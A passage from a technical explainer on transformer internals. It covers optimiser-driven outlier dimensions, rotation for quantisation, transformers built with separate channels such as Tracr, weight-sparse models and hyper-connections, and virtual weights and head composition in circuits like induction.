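Once the shared rotation was applied, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the components' weight matrices use, about as strong as in the baseline. With separate rotations, only slight tails remained in those coordinates, mainly in early layers. So the outliers follow the axes in which the weights are stored, and they depend on many layers sharing those axes.

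This pointed to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam, the usual choice, keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square for each weight separately, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, a gradient of $(3, 4)$ produces an update along $(1, 1)$. In rotated coordinates, where the same gradient is $(5, 0)$, the update is along $(1, 0)$, which is $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the original coordinates. So the direction of Adam's update depends on the axes. Plain gradient descent follows the gradient in either coordinate system, so a rotated training run stays a rotated copy of the original. Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause only provisionally. It was the strongest dependence on the axes that they had not ruled out, and they allowed that another mechanism might be responsible.

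### Later tests of the optimiser explanation

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly by keeping Adam's update rule but changing the axes along which it is applied. Its optimiser, OrthoAdam, rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the update back. The paper compares GPT-2-style models of 130 million parameters trained with OrthoAdam and with other optimisers. Some of these models also used a modified softmax whose attention weights may sum to less than one, so that a head need not attend to any token when no token is relevant.

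| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | LayerNorm | ordinary | 26.9 | 263.7 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, one constant | modified | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, one constant | modified | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | RMSNorm, one constant | modified | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| Plain gradient descent | RMSNorm, one constant | modified | 33.4 | 3.2 |
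| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one constant | modified | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one constant | ordinary | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, constant per coordinate | modified | 26.7 | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | modified | 26.6 | 188.4 |

The two gradient-descent models were trained for eight times as long as the others. RMSProp, like Adam, rescales each weight's update separately, and it also left kurtosis high. OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis to 3 with almost no increase in perplexity, which strongly supports the 2023 explanation.

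The last three rows complicate this, because even without the optimiser's preference for the axes, outliers came back when the normalisation had a learned constant for every coordinate. Folding removes those constants from a finished model, but during training each one is a separate parameter tied to one axis. This also explains why the earlier experiment seemed to rule out LayerNorm as a cause. If Adam and the per-coordinate constants can each produce outliers alone, removing only one of them won't eliminate the outliers.

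The ordinary softmax produces attention sinks. In longer training runs, Kaul and colleagues measured kurtosis at the first token separately from all other positions. In a 130M GPT-2 model with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 at the other positions, but only from 515 to 446 at the first token. They conclude that sinks and outlier dimensions are unrelated problems with separate fixes. Their Llama2-style model of the same size does not fit that conclusion, because OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax left kurtosis at the other positions at 170, and it fell to 6.9 only when they also changed the softmax.

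*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with SOAP, an optimiser that applies Adam's rule in rotated coordinates derived from the gradients. The paper's measure of kurtosis first averages each coordinate's size over many tokens, and has a minimum of 1. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, replacing AdamW, the common variant of Adam, with SOAP cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity. Kurtosis fell even though LayerNorm has per-coordinate constants, so the effect of those constants must depend on the rest of the set-up.

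He and colleagues also trained models with AdamW but without normalisation layers, making other changes to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged above 600 across layers in the standard design but peaked below 10 in the design without normalisation. Adam therefore does not always produce large outliers. Normalisation contributes even in its simplest form, which has no learned constants and cannot favour any axis. They attribute the extreme outliers of large language models to normalisation and Adam-like optimisers acting together.

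*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. It used Muon, an optimiser that replaces a gradient matrix $U \Sigma V^T$ with $U V^T$, setting all its singular values to one. If the gradient rotates, the update rotates with it. In models of 1.4 billion parameters, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) after 100 billion training tokens was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon alone, hardly an improvement.

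Adam still trained the embeddings in that Muon model, as is usual to save computation, but a model trained entirely without Adam still reached 361. The figure fell to 0.04 when the team combined Muon with a single normalisation constant and an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings. The matrix spreads any outliers from the embeddings over many coordinates. A model trained this way on a trillion tokens stayed free of outliers but still had attention sinks, which is consistent with the finding that GPT-2 medium keeps most of its sinks after its first-token vector has shrunk.

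Muon has since been used to train much larger models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among them, and reports that AdamW still handles embeddings, output projections and scalar parameters. Judging by the ablation of Park and colleagues, this combination would not by itself remove outlier dimensions, so a model trained with Muon may still have them.

### A special axis and a special direction

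Outliers cause problems for quantisation, which stores numbers in a few bits to save memory. Four bits allow 16 levels. If one coordinate holds 100 and the others lie around 1, levels spaced evenly from −100 to 100 are about 13 apart, and nearly all the other coordinates round to the same value. QuaRot rotates the stream of a trained model before quantisation. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a rotation that spreads the outlier evenly leaves $100/\sqrt{4096} \approx 1.6$ of it on each coordinate.

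Successors such as *ConQuR* (2026) learn a rotation instead of drawing one at random, and *GLF-Q* (2026) applies the method to transformers that process images. The weights can fully absorb the stream's rotation, but the neurons' nonlinearity prevents this inside the MLP, so some of these methods also compute a rotation there each time the model runs.

An outlier dimension appears when the stream contains a large vector in a fixed direction and that direction lies close to a coordinate axis. Rotating the basis of a finished model changes only how closely the vector lines up with an axis. The kurtosis falls, but the large vector is still there, and the components that read from the stream still respond to it. In LLaMA2 13B, for example, the vector that draws attention to the first token would do so equally well in any rotated copy of the model. *S2D* (2026) argues that the model didn't need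 the outliers, because rotation removes them without loss of performance, but that result shows only that the model didn't need the large vector to lie near an axis.

Changing how a model trains can remove the vector as well. In the 350-million-parameter GPT-2 models of Kaul and colleagues, the largest value at the first token averaged 40,196 across layers with standard training. The vector must be at least as long as its largest value. Models of this size normally have a stream of width 1,024, so even if a vector of that length were spread evenly, every coordinate would have a magnitude of at least $40{,}196/32 \approx 1{,}256$. With OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, the largest value was only 388, with almost no change in perplexity. The vector itself must therefore have been much shorter.

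These models did not need the vector because the modified softmax served the same function. Standard models may still need theirs. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites evidence that deleting such values can degrade a trained model, and *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) treats it as an open question whether they are incidental or necessary. Work before *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also did not explain why these values arise in one coordinate rather than another.

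Outliers may not be the only departure from the symmetry. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* finds subtler effects and concludes that the coordinates are neither arbitrary nor a set of interpretable axes. It suggests that a coordinate receiving most of its input from a few MLP neurons could come to represent what those neurons respond to, which would pass the neurons' privileged basis on to the stream. This doesn't explain why training concentrates a neuron's output weights on single coordinates, since a rotated copy of the model has the same neurons but no such coordinate. The Adam optimizer is an obvious candidate explanation, but the paper leaves testing the idea to future work.

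We can distinguish claims about directions from claims about axes by rotating the model and checking whether they still hold. Rotation breaks the claim "coordinate 138 is unusually large" but preserves "the unembedding hardly responds to these twelve directions," because the directions turn with the weights. It also preserves angles between subspaces and the claim that many components read from or write to the same subspace. Stretching the stream would change those angles. The symmetry means that no direction is special before training, but training can still make some directions matter far more than others, whether or not they align with the axes.

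*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) studies a direction of this second kind, the unembedding vector of the token that the model is about to predict. This vector changes with the prediction, so it cannot be a fixed axis. Guda, the paper's author, reports in a post that it lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which the stream varies most between prompts. Such angles are not very surprising, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions are usually even closer to perpendicular.

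The interventions are more informative. After excluding the prediction direction from the analysis, Guda scrambled the stream within the few remaining directions with the most variation, at about 70 per cent of the model's depth, while the model generated text. This changed the first generated token for 64 per cent of prompts. When a random 12-dimensional subspace was scrambled the same way, the text first diverged after about 23 tokens on average. Part of that gap may arise because scrambling the directions with the most variation probably moves the stream further.

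## Transformers built with separate channels

In an ordinary transformer, any component can write along any direction in the residual stream, and training determines which directions components share. Researchers have built transformers that give each variable its own subspace, either by setting the weights by hand or by constraining training. These models help distinguish what the architecture requires from what training tends to produce.

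### Compiled and appended variables

Two transformer designs from 2023 keep variables completely separate. Both handle only small tasks and are now mainly of historical interest, but they show exactly what a dedicated channel would be.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do, into transformer weights without any training. The compiler turns operations on a single position into MLPs, and operations that select positions and average over them into attention heads. It gives every variable its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others, and reserves that subspace for the variable in every layer.

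One of their examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its stream has 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant), and the other two hold the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the text "x a c x", three of the coordinates end up with these values:

| Coordinate | x | a | c | x | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token is "x" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | embedding |
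| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | MLP |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | attention head |

The MLP reads each token and writes 1 to `is_x` if the token is "x". The head then attends equally to every token up to the current one and averages `is_x` over them. Its value subspace is the `is_x` axis and its write subspace is the `frac_prevs` axis, so its OV matrix has rank one, with a single nonzero entry out of 196. No other component writes to either axis, so any value on `is_x` must come from the MLP.

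The compiled model is a standard transformer except that it lacks normalisation, and Lindner and colleagues point out that training could in principle find weights like these. They also tested a stream too narrow to keep everything separate. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that compresses the 14 coordinates into fewer, with every component reading and writing through it. With six dimensions, the model still did the task as well as before.

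With eight dimensions, the variables that matter for the answer mostly kept a dimension each, and the model dropped unneeded tokens. The position coordinates, only one of which is active at a time, shared non-orthogonal directions. In a second program, which sorts numbers, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate but worked differently inside, even though gradient descent could change only one matrix. The original model's assigned layout stored each number's target position by setting one of several coordinates to 1, whereas the compressed model stored it as a magnitude along a single dimension.

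Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained models with separate variables instead of compiling them. Each head appends its output to the stream. This is equivalent to adding the output to a wider stream in which that slot was still zero, so appending is a restricted form of ordinary addition. Each variable takes one of $k$ values and occupies $k$ coordinates, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the final stream has $(2 + LH)k$ coordinates, with $k$ for the token, $k$ for the position and $k$ for each head's output.

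Each head chooses one slot for its query, one for its key and one for its value. If there are three slots and the head takes its query from the second, then

$$W_Q^T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I_k & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I_k$ is the identity matrix. This copies the second slot and ignores the other two. A choice between slots has no gradient, so each head starts with a mixture of slots, which training gradually sharpens until only one is left. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), a recent study of these models, describes the procedure. Friedman and colleagues then convert the trained model into a Python program that computes exactly the same function.

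One of their models learned the induction circuit. Its previous-token head writes to a new slot, and the induction head reads its key from that slot and its query and value from the token slot. Researchers can look up in the program which slot carries the preceding token's identity, whereas in GPT-2 small they need experiments to find the subspace that carries it.

The tasks included sorting, recognising balanced brackets and finding names in text. According to the abstract, the models performed on a par with standard transformers of comparable size, but the introduction describes only "reasonable performance". Neither claim covers general language modelling.

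### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, kept the shared stream but limited how many of its coordinates each component can read from or write to. They trained GPT-2-style language models on Python code and, after every optimiser step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They reduced the share of weights kept over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also zeroed all but the largest quarter of the values at each read and write. Both operations act on individual coordinates, so the stream can no longer be rotated freely and a single coordinate can acquire a meaning.

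Most of their models have a residual stream of width 2,048. In a dense layer with GPT-2's proportions, each coordinate of the stream would have 24,576 connections, of which 8,192 go to the queries, keys, values and outputs of the heads and 16,384 go to the inputs and outputs of the neurons. Keeping one weight in 1,000 leaves each coordinate with about 25 connections on average.

To test whether this makes models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything outside it at its average value. These circuits consist of single neurons, single channels inside a head, and reads or writes of single stream coordinates, all much smaller units than whole heads. At equal prediction loss, circuits in sparse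 models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The clearest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron writes a positive value to one coordinate at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron writes to another coordinate, using a positive value for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. A later head reads the first coordinate through its key and the second through its value, so it attends to the opening mark and retrieves its type. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Four such units in a dense model of width 2,048 would have 16,384 connections.

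Another circuit detects whether a list of brackets is nested. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far and stores the result on one coordinate. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long enough list would dilute the average and make the model fail. The model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

This circuit is less tidy, however, because two attention layers write to the coordinate for nesting depth and the circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that in harder tasks a concept is often still spread over several nodes, which are also used for other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) nevertheless reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights are individually interpretable, far more than in a dense control model.

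Gao and colleagues found that, with the total number of parameters fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors handle solid blocks of numbers far better than scattered ones, and because the current training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce the extra computation but not to match dense models.

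They also used a sparse model to examine a dense one by training maps that translate between the two models' residual streams. They switched the sparse model's coordinate for quotation mark type from double to single, translated that change, and added it to the dense model's stream. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. This preliminary result suggests that the dense model stores the same variable along a direction that need not line up with any coordinate.

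### Several copies of the stream

Another group of designs changes the stream to improve performance, with no aim of making it legible. In an ordinary stream, as *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) puts the problem, whatever an early layer writes has to compete with everything written after it. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, widened the stream into $n$ parallel copies, usually four, each with the full width $d$. If the copies are the columns of a matrix $X$, a layer $F$ updates them by

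$$X' = XM + F(Xa)\,b^T.$$

The layer combines the copies into its input using the weights in the vector $a$, and adds its output to each copy using the weights in $b$. The $n$ by $n$ matrix $M$ mixes the copies. With one copy and all weights equal to one, this is the ordinary stream. At the start of training, every copy holds the embedding, each layer reads one copy and writes equally to all of them, and there is no mixing. The copies are therefore identical until training changes the weights. In the version that worked best, $a$, $b$ and $M$ also depend on the stream's current contents.

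Four copies added only 0.03 per cent to the parameter count of a billion-parameter model. After 500 billion training tokens, the loss on one validation set was 2.811 for the ordinary model, 2.802 with two copies, 2.781 with four and 2.778 with eight. With learned weights but only one copy, the loss was 2.819, slightly worse than the ordinary model, so the gain depends on having several copies.

Each layer's input is still a weighted sum of everything earlier layers wrote. In an ordinary stream all the weights are one, but here each pair of layers can have a different weight. Zhu and colleagues found that most layers relied mainly on the few layers just before them, while some of the earliest layers contributed almost everywhere. The token embedding contributed to most layers but not to the final prediction. Training can therefore weaken the connection between two layers without changing the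 matrices inside either layer.

The design's weakness is that signals pass through a long series of mixing matrices. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found that the combined mixing in a 27-billion-parameter model could amplify a signal by a factor of up to about 3,000, and that training became unstable. Their manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) require the entries of $M$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one, so mixing can only average the copies and leaves their total unchanged. This reduced the largest amplification to about 1.6.

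With four copies, the constrained model took 6.7 per cent longer to train. It scored 51.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, compared with 48.9 for unconstrained hyper-connections and 43.8 for an ordinary stream. DeepSeek has since used the design in its released models, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports.

The copies can keep writes separate, but none is reserved for a particular component or variable. If two layers write along the same direction, one to the first copy and the other to the second, a later layer with $a = (1, 0)$ receives only the first write. In an ordinary stream, no later component could separate the two. Every layer can read from and write to every copy, and all the heads in a layer receive the same combination of copies, so they still have to pick out signals by direction. The definition of a read subspace also needs qualifying when $a$ depends on the input, because the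 directions of the widened stream that a component responds to then vary with the input instead of being fixed after training.

Mixing also gradually removes any separation between the copies. If each layer keeps 90 per cent of a copy's content in place and moves 10 per cent to the other copy, a signal of 10 on the first copy becomes 9 on the first and 1 on the second after one layer, and about 5.5 and 4.5 after ten. Without mixing, a signal stays on its copy. *GHC* (2026) calls this variant identity hyper-connections.

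It is unsettled whether models need the mixing. Xie and colleagues attribute 0.022 of a total loss reduction of 0.027 to it, whereas *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites earlier work in which models without mixing kept most of their quality. The two findings may be compatible, because Xie and colleagues added the mixing before the learned reading and writing weights, so their comparison includes no model with those weights but without mixing.

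*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* also cites analyses showing that trained models use the copies unevenly and partly redundantly, so a model with four copies does not have four equally useful channels. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different copies on different objectives, which brings them closer to dedicated channels.

The transformer architecture allows variables to share subspaces but does not require it, since a wide enough standard transformer can hold Tracr's separate variables. Training favours sharing because width is limited and a model predicts better when it uses more connections. The losses reported by Gao and colleagues are the most direct evidence for this. The gains from hyper-connections are weaker evidence, because those models differ from ordinary ones in more than width. Small models can be built with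 legible channels for simple behaviours, but doing the same for large models currently takes too much computation.

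## Virtual weights between distant components

In a compiled or weight-sparse transformer, one can look up which component uses what another has written. One can't do this in an ordinary transformer, but its weights determine the direct connection between any two components, however many layers lie between them. This connection is the later component's read matrix multiplied by the earlier component's write matrix.

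### Multiplying a reader by a writer

Take a component that reads the stream at position $i$ through a matrix $R$. Each earlier write there is the writing component's output matrix $W_c$ times its internal vector $n_c$, so, leaving normalisation aside, the reader receives

$$R\,x_i = R\,x_i^0 + \sum_c R\,W_c\, n_c.$$

Each earlier component has its own term in this sum, which contains no weights from any other earlier component. Elhage and colleagues named the product $RW_c$ a virtual weight. It works like the weight matrix between two neighbouring layers of a simple network, although the model never stores it. It also doesn't depend on the stream's arbitrary coordinates, because changing them by an invertible matrix $T$ turns $R$ into $RT^{-1}$ and $W_c$ into $TW_c$, and $T$ cancels in the product.

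The virtual weight between two neurons is the dot product of the later neuron's input vector with the earlier neuron's output vector. Suppose neuron A writes along $(1, 2, 0)$ and neuron B, several layers later, reads along $(3, 1, 5)$. The virtual weight is $3 + 2 + 0 = 5$. If A's activation is 2, A writes $(2, 4, 0)$ and B receives $6 + 4 = 10$ from it, which is five times A's activation.

For two whole MLP layers, the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ holds one such number for every pair of neurons. In GPT-2 small, this matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, with about 9.4 million entries, and its rank cannot exceed 768 because everything passes through the 768-dimensional stream. The model's 12 MLP layers form 66 pairs, which gives about 620 million virtual weights between neurons. These all come from 22 input and output matrices with about 52 million entries in total, so training can't set each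 virtual weight independently, and some end up large without doing anything useful.

### From tokens to heads, neurons and logits

The embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one column per vocabulary token, also writes to the residual stream. Multiplying it by a head's key matrix gives $W_K^T W_E$, whose columns are the keys that each token would produce from its embedding alone. The query and value matrices give each token's queries and values in the same way. Multiplying the head's QK matrix by the embedding matrix on both sides gives $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$, a table of how strongly each token, as the query, attends to every token. With GPT-2's vocabulary the table has about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most 64.

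At the other end of the model, the unembedding reads from the residual stream. The vector $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ gives the amount that one unit of a neuron's activation adds directly to each logit. This is the whole effect of neurons in the last MLP layer, apart from the final normalisation. Earlier neurons can also affect the logits through later components.

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by the embedding matrix gives $W_U W_E$, which describes what each token contributes to the prediction without passing through any attention or MLP layer. This path depends only on the current token, so it can only help predict which tokens tend to come next after that token. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" often following "Barack".

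The path from the embedding to the unembedding can also pass through an attention head. In a model with one layer of attention and no MLPs, the logits are the sum of the direct path and one term per head. In each head's term, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives the effect of each attended token on the logit of each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in such a model copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's logit.

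These tables also explain some mistakes. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". This helps predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But what the head writes depends only on the token it attends to, so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the expanded weights. A single head can't avoid them, because separate matrices determine where it attends and what it writes.

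The product $w_{\text{in}}^T W_E$ gives the effect of the current token on a neuron with input weights $w_{\text{in}}$, and $w_{\text{in}}^T W_{OV} W_E$ gives the effect of a token to which a particular head attends. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a convolutional network, except that the neuron has a separate set of weights for each head rather than for each neighbouring position. The correspondence is exact if a head always attends to the previous token. For other heads, the "position" can be something like the last verb.

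### One head's write in another head's attention score

An attention score depends on the stream at two positions, and an earlier head may have written at both. Call the earlier head the writer and the later one the reader. At position $i$ the writer adds $W_{OV}u_i$, where $u_i$ is the average of the stream vectors it attended to from there, weighted by its attention pattern. Let $\bar{x}_i$ be the remainder of the stream, so that $x_i = \bar{x}_i + W_{OV}u_i$. Substituting this into the reader's score $x_i^T W_{QK}\,x_j$, before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, gives four terms, as Wang sets out:

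$$\begin{aligned} x_i^T W_{QK}\,x_j ={}& \bar{x}_i^T W_{QK}\,\bar{x}_j + \bar{x}_i^T\, W_{QK}W_{OV}\, u_j \\ &+ u_i^T\, W_{OV}^T W_{QK}\,\bar{x}_j + u_i^T\, W_{OV}^T W_{QK} W_{OV}\, u_j. \end{aligned}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ belongs to the reader and $W_{OV}$ to the writer. The first term doesn't involve the writer at all.

In the second term, the writer's output enters through the reader's key at position $j$. This is K-composition, with virtual weight $W_{QK}W_{OV}$. In the third term, it enters through the reader's query at position $i$. This is Q-composition, with virtual weight $W_{QK}^T W_{OV}$. The transpose appears because the query is on the other side of the QK matrix. The fourth term contains the writer's output in both the query and the key.

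Suppose, for example, that the reader's query and key each depend on one direction of the stream, and the score is the product of the two readings. On the query side, the writer contributes 3 and the rest of the stream contributes 2. On the key side, the writer contributes 4 and the rest contributes 1. The score is $(3 + 2)(4 + 1) = 25$. Of this, $2 \cdot 1 = 2$ does not involve the writer, $2 \cdot 4 = 8$ involves it only through the key, $3 \cdot 1 = 3$ only through the query, and $3 \cdot 4 = 12$ through both.

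Wang does not count the fourth term as a separate connection, because its matrix contains both of the other products and is zero if either of them is. Wang compared their sizes with the composition score, which divides the Frobenius norm of a product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the norms of its factors. Across all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small, the score for the fourth term was at most 0.35 times the smaller of the K- and Q-composition scores. The score compares only matrices, so the fourth term can still be the largest on a particular input, as it is in the example.

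### Composition through values

The writer's output can also enter the reader's values. This is V-composition. It leaves the reader's attention pattern alone and changes what the reader moves. At position $i$ the reader writes a weighted sum of its OV matrix applied to the stream at each position $j$, and part of that stream is what the writer brought there from positions $k$. With $r$ for the reader and $w$ for the writer, that part is

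$$\sum_j A^r_{ij}\, W_{OV}^r \sum_k A^w_{jk}\, W_{OV}^w\, x_k = \sum_k \big(A^r A^w\big)_{ik}\; W_{OV}^r W_{OV}^w\; x_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the stream as the writer read it. The right-hand side has the form of a single head's output. Its attention pattern is the product of the two patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head.

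For example, two previous-token heads in different layers form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. If the later head divides its attention equally between positions 5 and 8, and the earlier head attends from position 5 to position 2 and from position 8 to position 7, the virtual head places half its attention on position 2 and half on position 7. Its attention weights still sum to one, like those of any head.

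K- and Q-composition can't be reduced to a new head in this way because they change the reading head's attention score, which goes through the softmax together with the scores of all the other positions.

Virtual heads far outnumber ordinary ones. GPT-2 small has 144 ordinary heads, 9,504 virtual heads made from two of them and 380,160 made from three. Elhage and colleagues suggest that virtual heads may suit small tasks, such as carrying the tense of a previous verb, for which an ordinary head with 64 dimensions and its own attention pattern would be wasteful. Most of the matrix products that define these virtual heads may be close to zero.

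To find out whether virtual heads mattered in a two-layer attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues measured the loss while limiting how many heads a path could pass through. They ran the model once and recorded its attention patterns, which they kept fixed in all later runs. In the second run, they saved each head's output but added zero to the stream instead, so only the direct path from the embedding reached the logits. In the third, they added the outputs saved in the second, which let through paths with one head, and saved the new outputs. In the fourth, they added those new outputs, which let through paths with two heads.

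The last step improved the loss only a little, so virtual heads contributed little to that model. Because the patterns were fixed, the test covers V-composition only and says nothing about the other two kinds. Elhage and colleagues also expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small does use V-composition, from the duplicate-token heads to the inhibition heads. The next link, from the inhibition heads to the name-movers, is Q-composition. The whole chain has the virtual weight

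$$W_{QK}^{\text{name-mover}\,T}\; W_{OV}^{\text{inhibition}}\; W_{OV}^{\text{duplicate}}.$$

### Induction as K-composition

For the text "Harry Potter … Harry", write $e_H$ and $e_P$ for the embeddings of the two tokens, and ignore positions and other components.

1. At "Potter", the previous-token head attends to "Harry" and writes $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_H$. The stream there is now $e_P + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_H$.
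2. At the second "Harry", the induction head forms its query from $e_H$. At "Potter", it forms its key from both parts of the stream.
3. Its attention score for "Potter" therefore includes the K-composition term $e_H^T\, W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_H$.
4. If this term is large enough, the softmax puts most of the head's attention on "Potter", and the OV matrix copies $e_P$ towards the output.

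The two vectors that match in step 3 can be quite different. The query comes from "Harry" as the current token, while the key comes from "Harry" as the preceding token, which the previous-token head may have written to a different subspace. The reader's QK matrix has to match the two, and the virtual weight $W_{QK}W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ shows whether it does.

The mechanism should work for any token. The table $W_E^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E$ has a row for each current token and a column for each preceding token. If its diagonal entries are large and positive, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This is why the head can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens.

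Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to check this without inspecting billions of entries. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens maps to a positive multiple of itself, so on the whole these tokens match, or copy, themselves. In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common. For every induction head in their two-layer model, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive in both the table that matches tokens and the one that copies them. They had selected these heads for their strong K-composition, but strength alone doesn't favour either sign, so the test was not circular.

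However, positive eigenvalues do not prove copying. The matrix with rows $(-1, -2)$ and $(4, 5)$ has eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet the first token lowers its own score.

Elhage and colleagues first reported that the only significant composition in this model was K-composition, from a single previous-token head to the induction heads. They later found a bug in the code behind the diagram. For K-composition, the code had measured something closer to whether the induction head builds its query from the same subspace that the earlier head moved information into. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is still important, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, which can let them match more context than one preceding token.

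The same connection exists in GPT-2 small, a larger model that also has MLPs. Using only the model's weights, Wang found that a previous-token head, head 11 in layer 4 (counting from zero), had the highest K-composition score of all possible writers for each of the five induction heads. Models like GPT-2 that store positions in the stream could also implement induction differently. An early head can attend to the earlier "Harry" and copy its position. A later head then uses that position to attend to the token after it.

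### What a fixed product leaves out

A virtual weight describes only the direct path from a write to a read. The actual effect of one component on another also depends on four other things.

**Normalisation.** When every part of the normalisation except the division is folded into the reader's weights, a writer contributes $\frac{1}{s}RW_c\,n_c$, where $s$ is the scale by which the model divides the stream. In the example of neurons A and B, the contribution of 10 becomes 5 if the scale is 2, and 1 if it is 10. Researchers usually record the scale on the input they are studying and treat it as a constant. The writers' contributions then add up exactly, but only for that input. Treating the scale as a constant also leaves out the effect of writes that act by changing it, such as those of entropy neurons.

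Elhage and colleagues hoped that future models might use batch normalisation, whose scale is fixed after training and can also be folded into the weights. The fine-tuned GPT-2 models of Baroni and colleagues divide by a constant, so the reservation about normalisation no longer applies to them.

**Other paths.** A component between the writer and the reader may respond to the write by adding its own. Suppose neuron C sits between A and B, reads along $(0.2, 0.4, 0)$ and writes along $(-1, -2, 0)$. When A writes $(2, 4, 0)$, C reads $0.4 + 1.6 = 2$. If its nonlinear function leaves positive numbers unchanged, C writes $(-2, -4, 0)$, which removes A's write. B receives nothing, although the virtual weight from A to B is still 5. The path through C has a weight of 1 from A to C and −5 from C to B, and their product, −5, cancels the direct path.

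Trained models may contain such erasers. Elhage and colleagues observed neurons whose input and output vectors point in nearly opposite directions, and heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in their OV matrices. They suggest that these components free up space in the residual stream, perhaps only under certain conditions.

The remedy is to add up the paths. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a signal can pass through one of 12 heads or stay on the stream, so ten layers give $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, paths even without the MLPs. If the attention patterns and normalisation scales are constants, everything except the MLPs is linear, and a single backward pass from the reading component computes the sum over all these paths without listing them.

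**Nonlinear functions.** A virtual weight into a neuron gives one component's contribution to the input of the neuron's nonlinear function. If that function sets negative numbers to zero and other components have contributed a total of −3, a contribution of 2 has no effect, and one of 4 produces an activation of 1. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat each neuron as the end of one path, which explains its input, and the start of another, which traces the effects of its output.

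For attention, the obstacle is the softmax. If 101 positions have a score of 0 and K-composition adds 6 to one of them, that position gets 80 per cent of the attention. If it adds 12, the position gets 99.9 per cent, so doubling the term far less than doubles its effect. The usual remedy is to hold the attention pattern fixed, but this doesn't explain why the head attends to those positions. The scores can be studied separately with the four-term expansion. Gradients are not a safe substitute. Elhage and colleagues note that when an induction head attends very confidently, its softmax is saturated, so the gradient through its key is small even when the key determines where the head attends.

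**Rotary position encoding.** With this encoding, the score becomes

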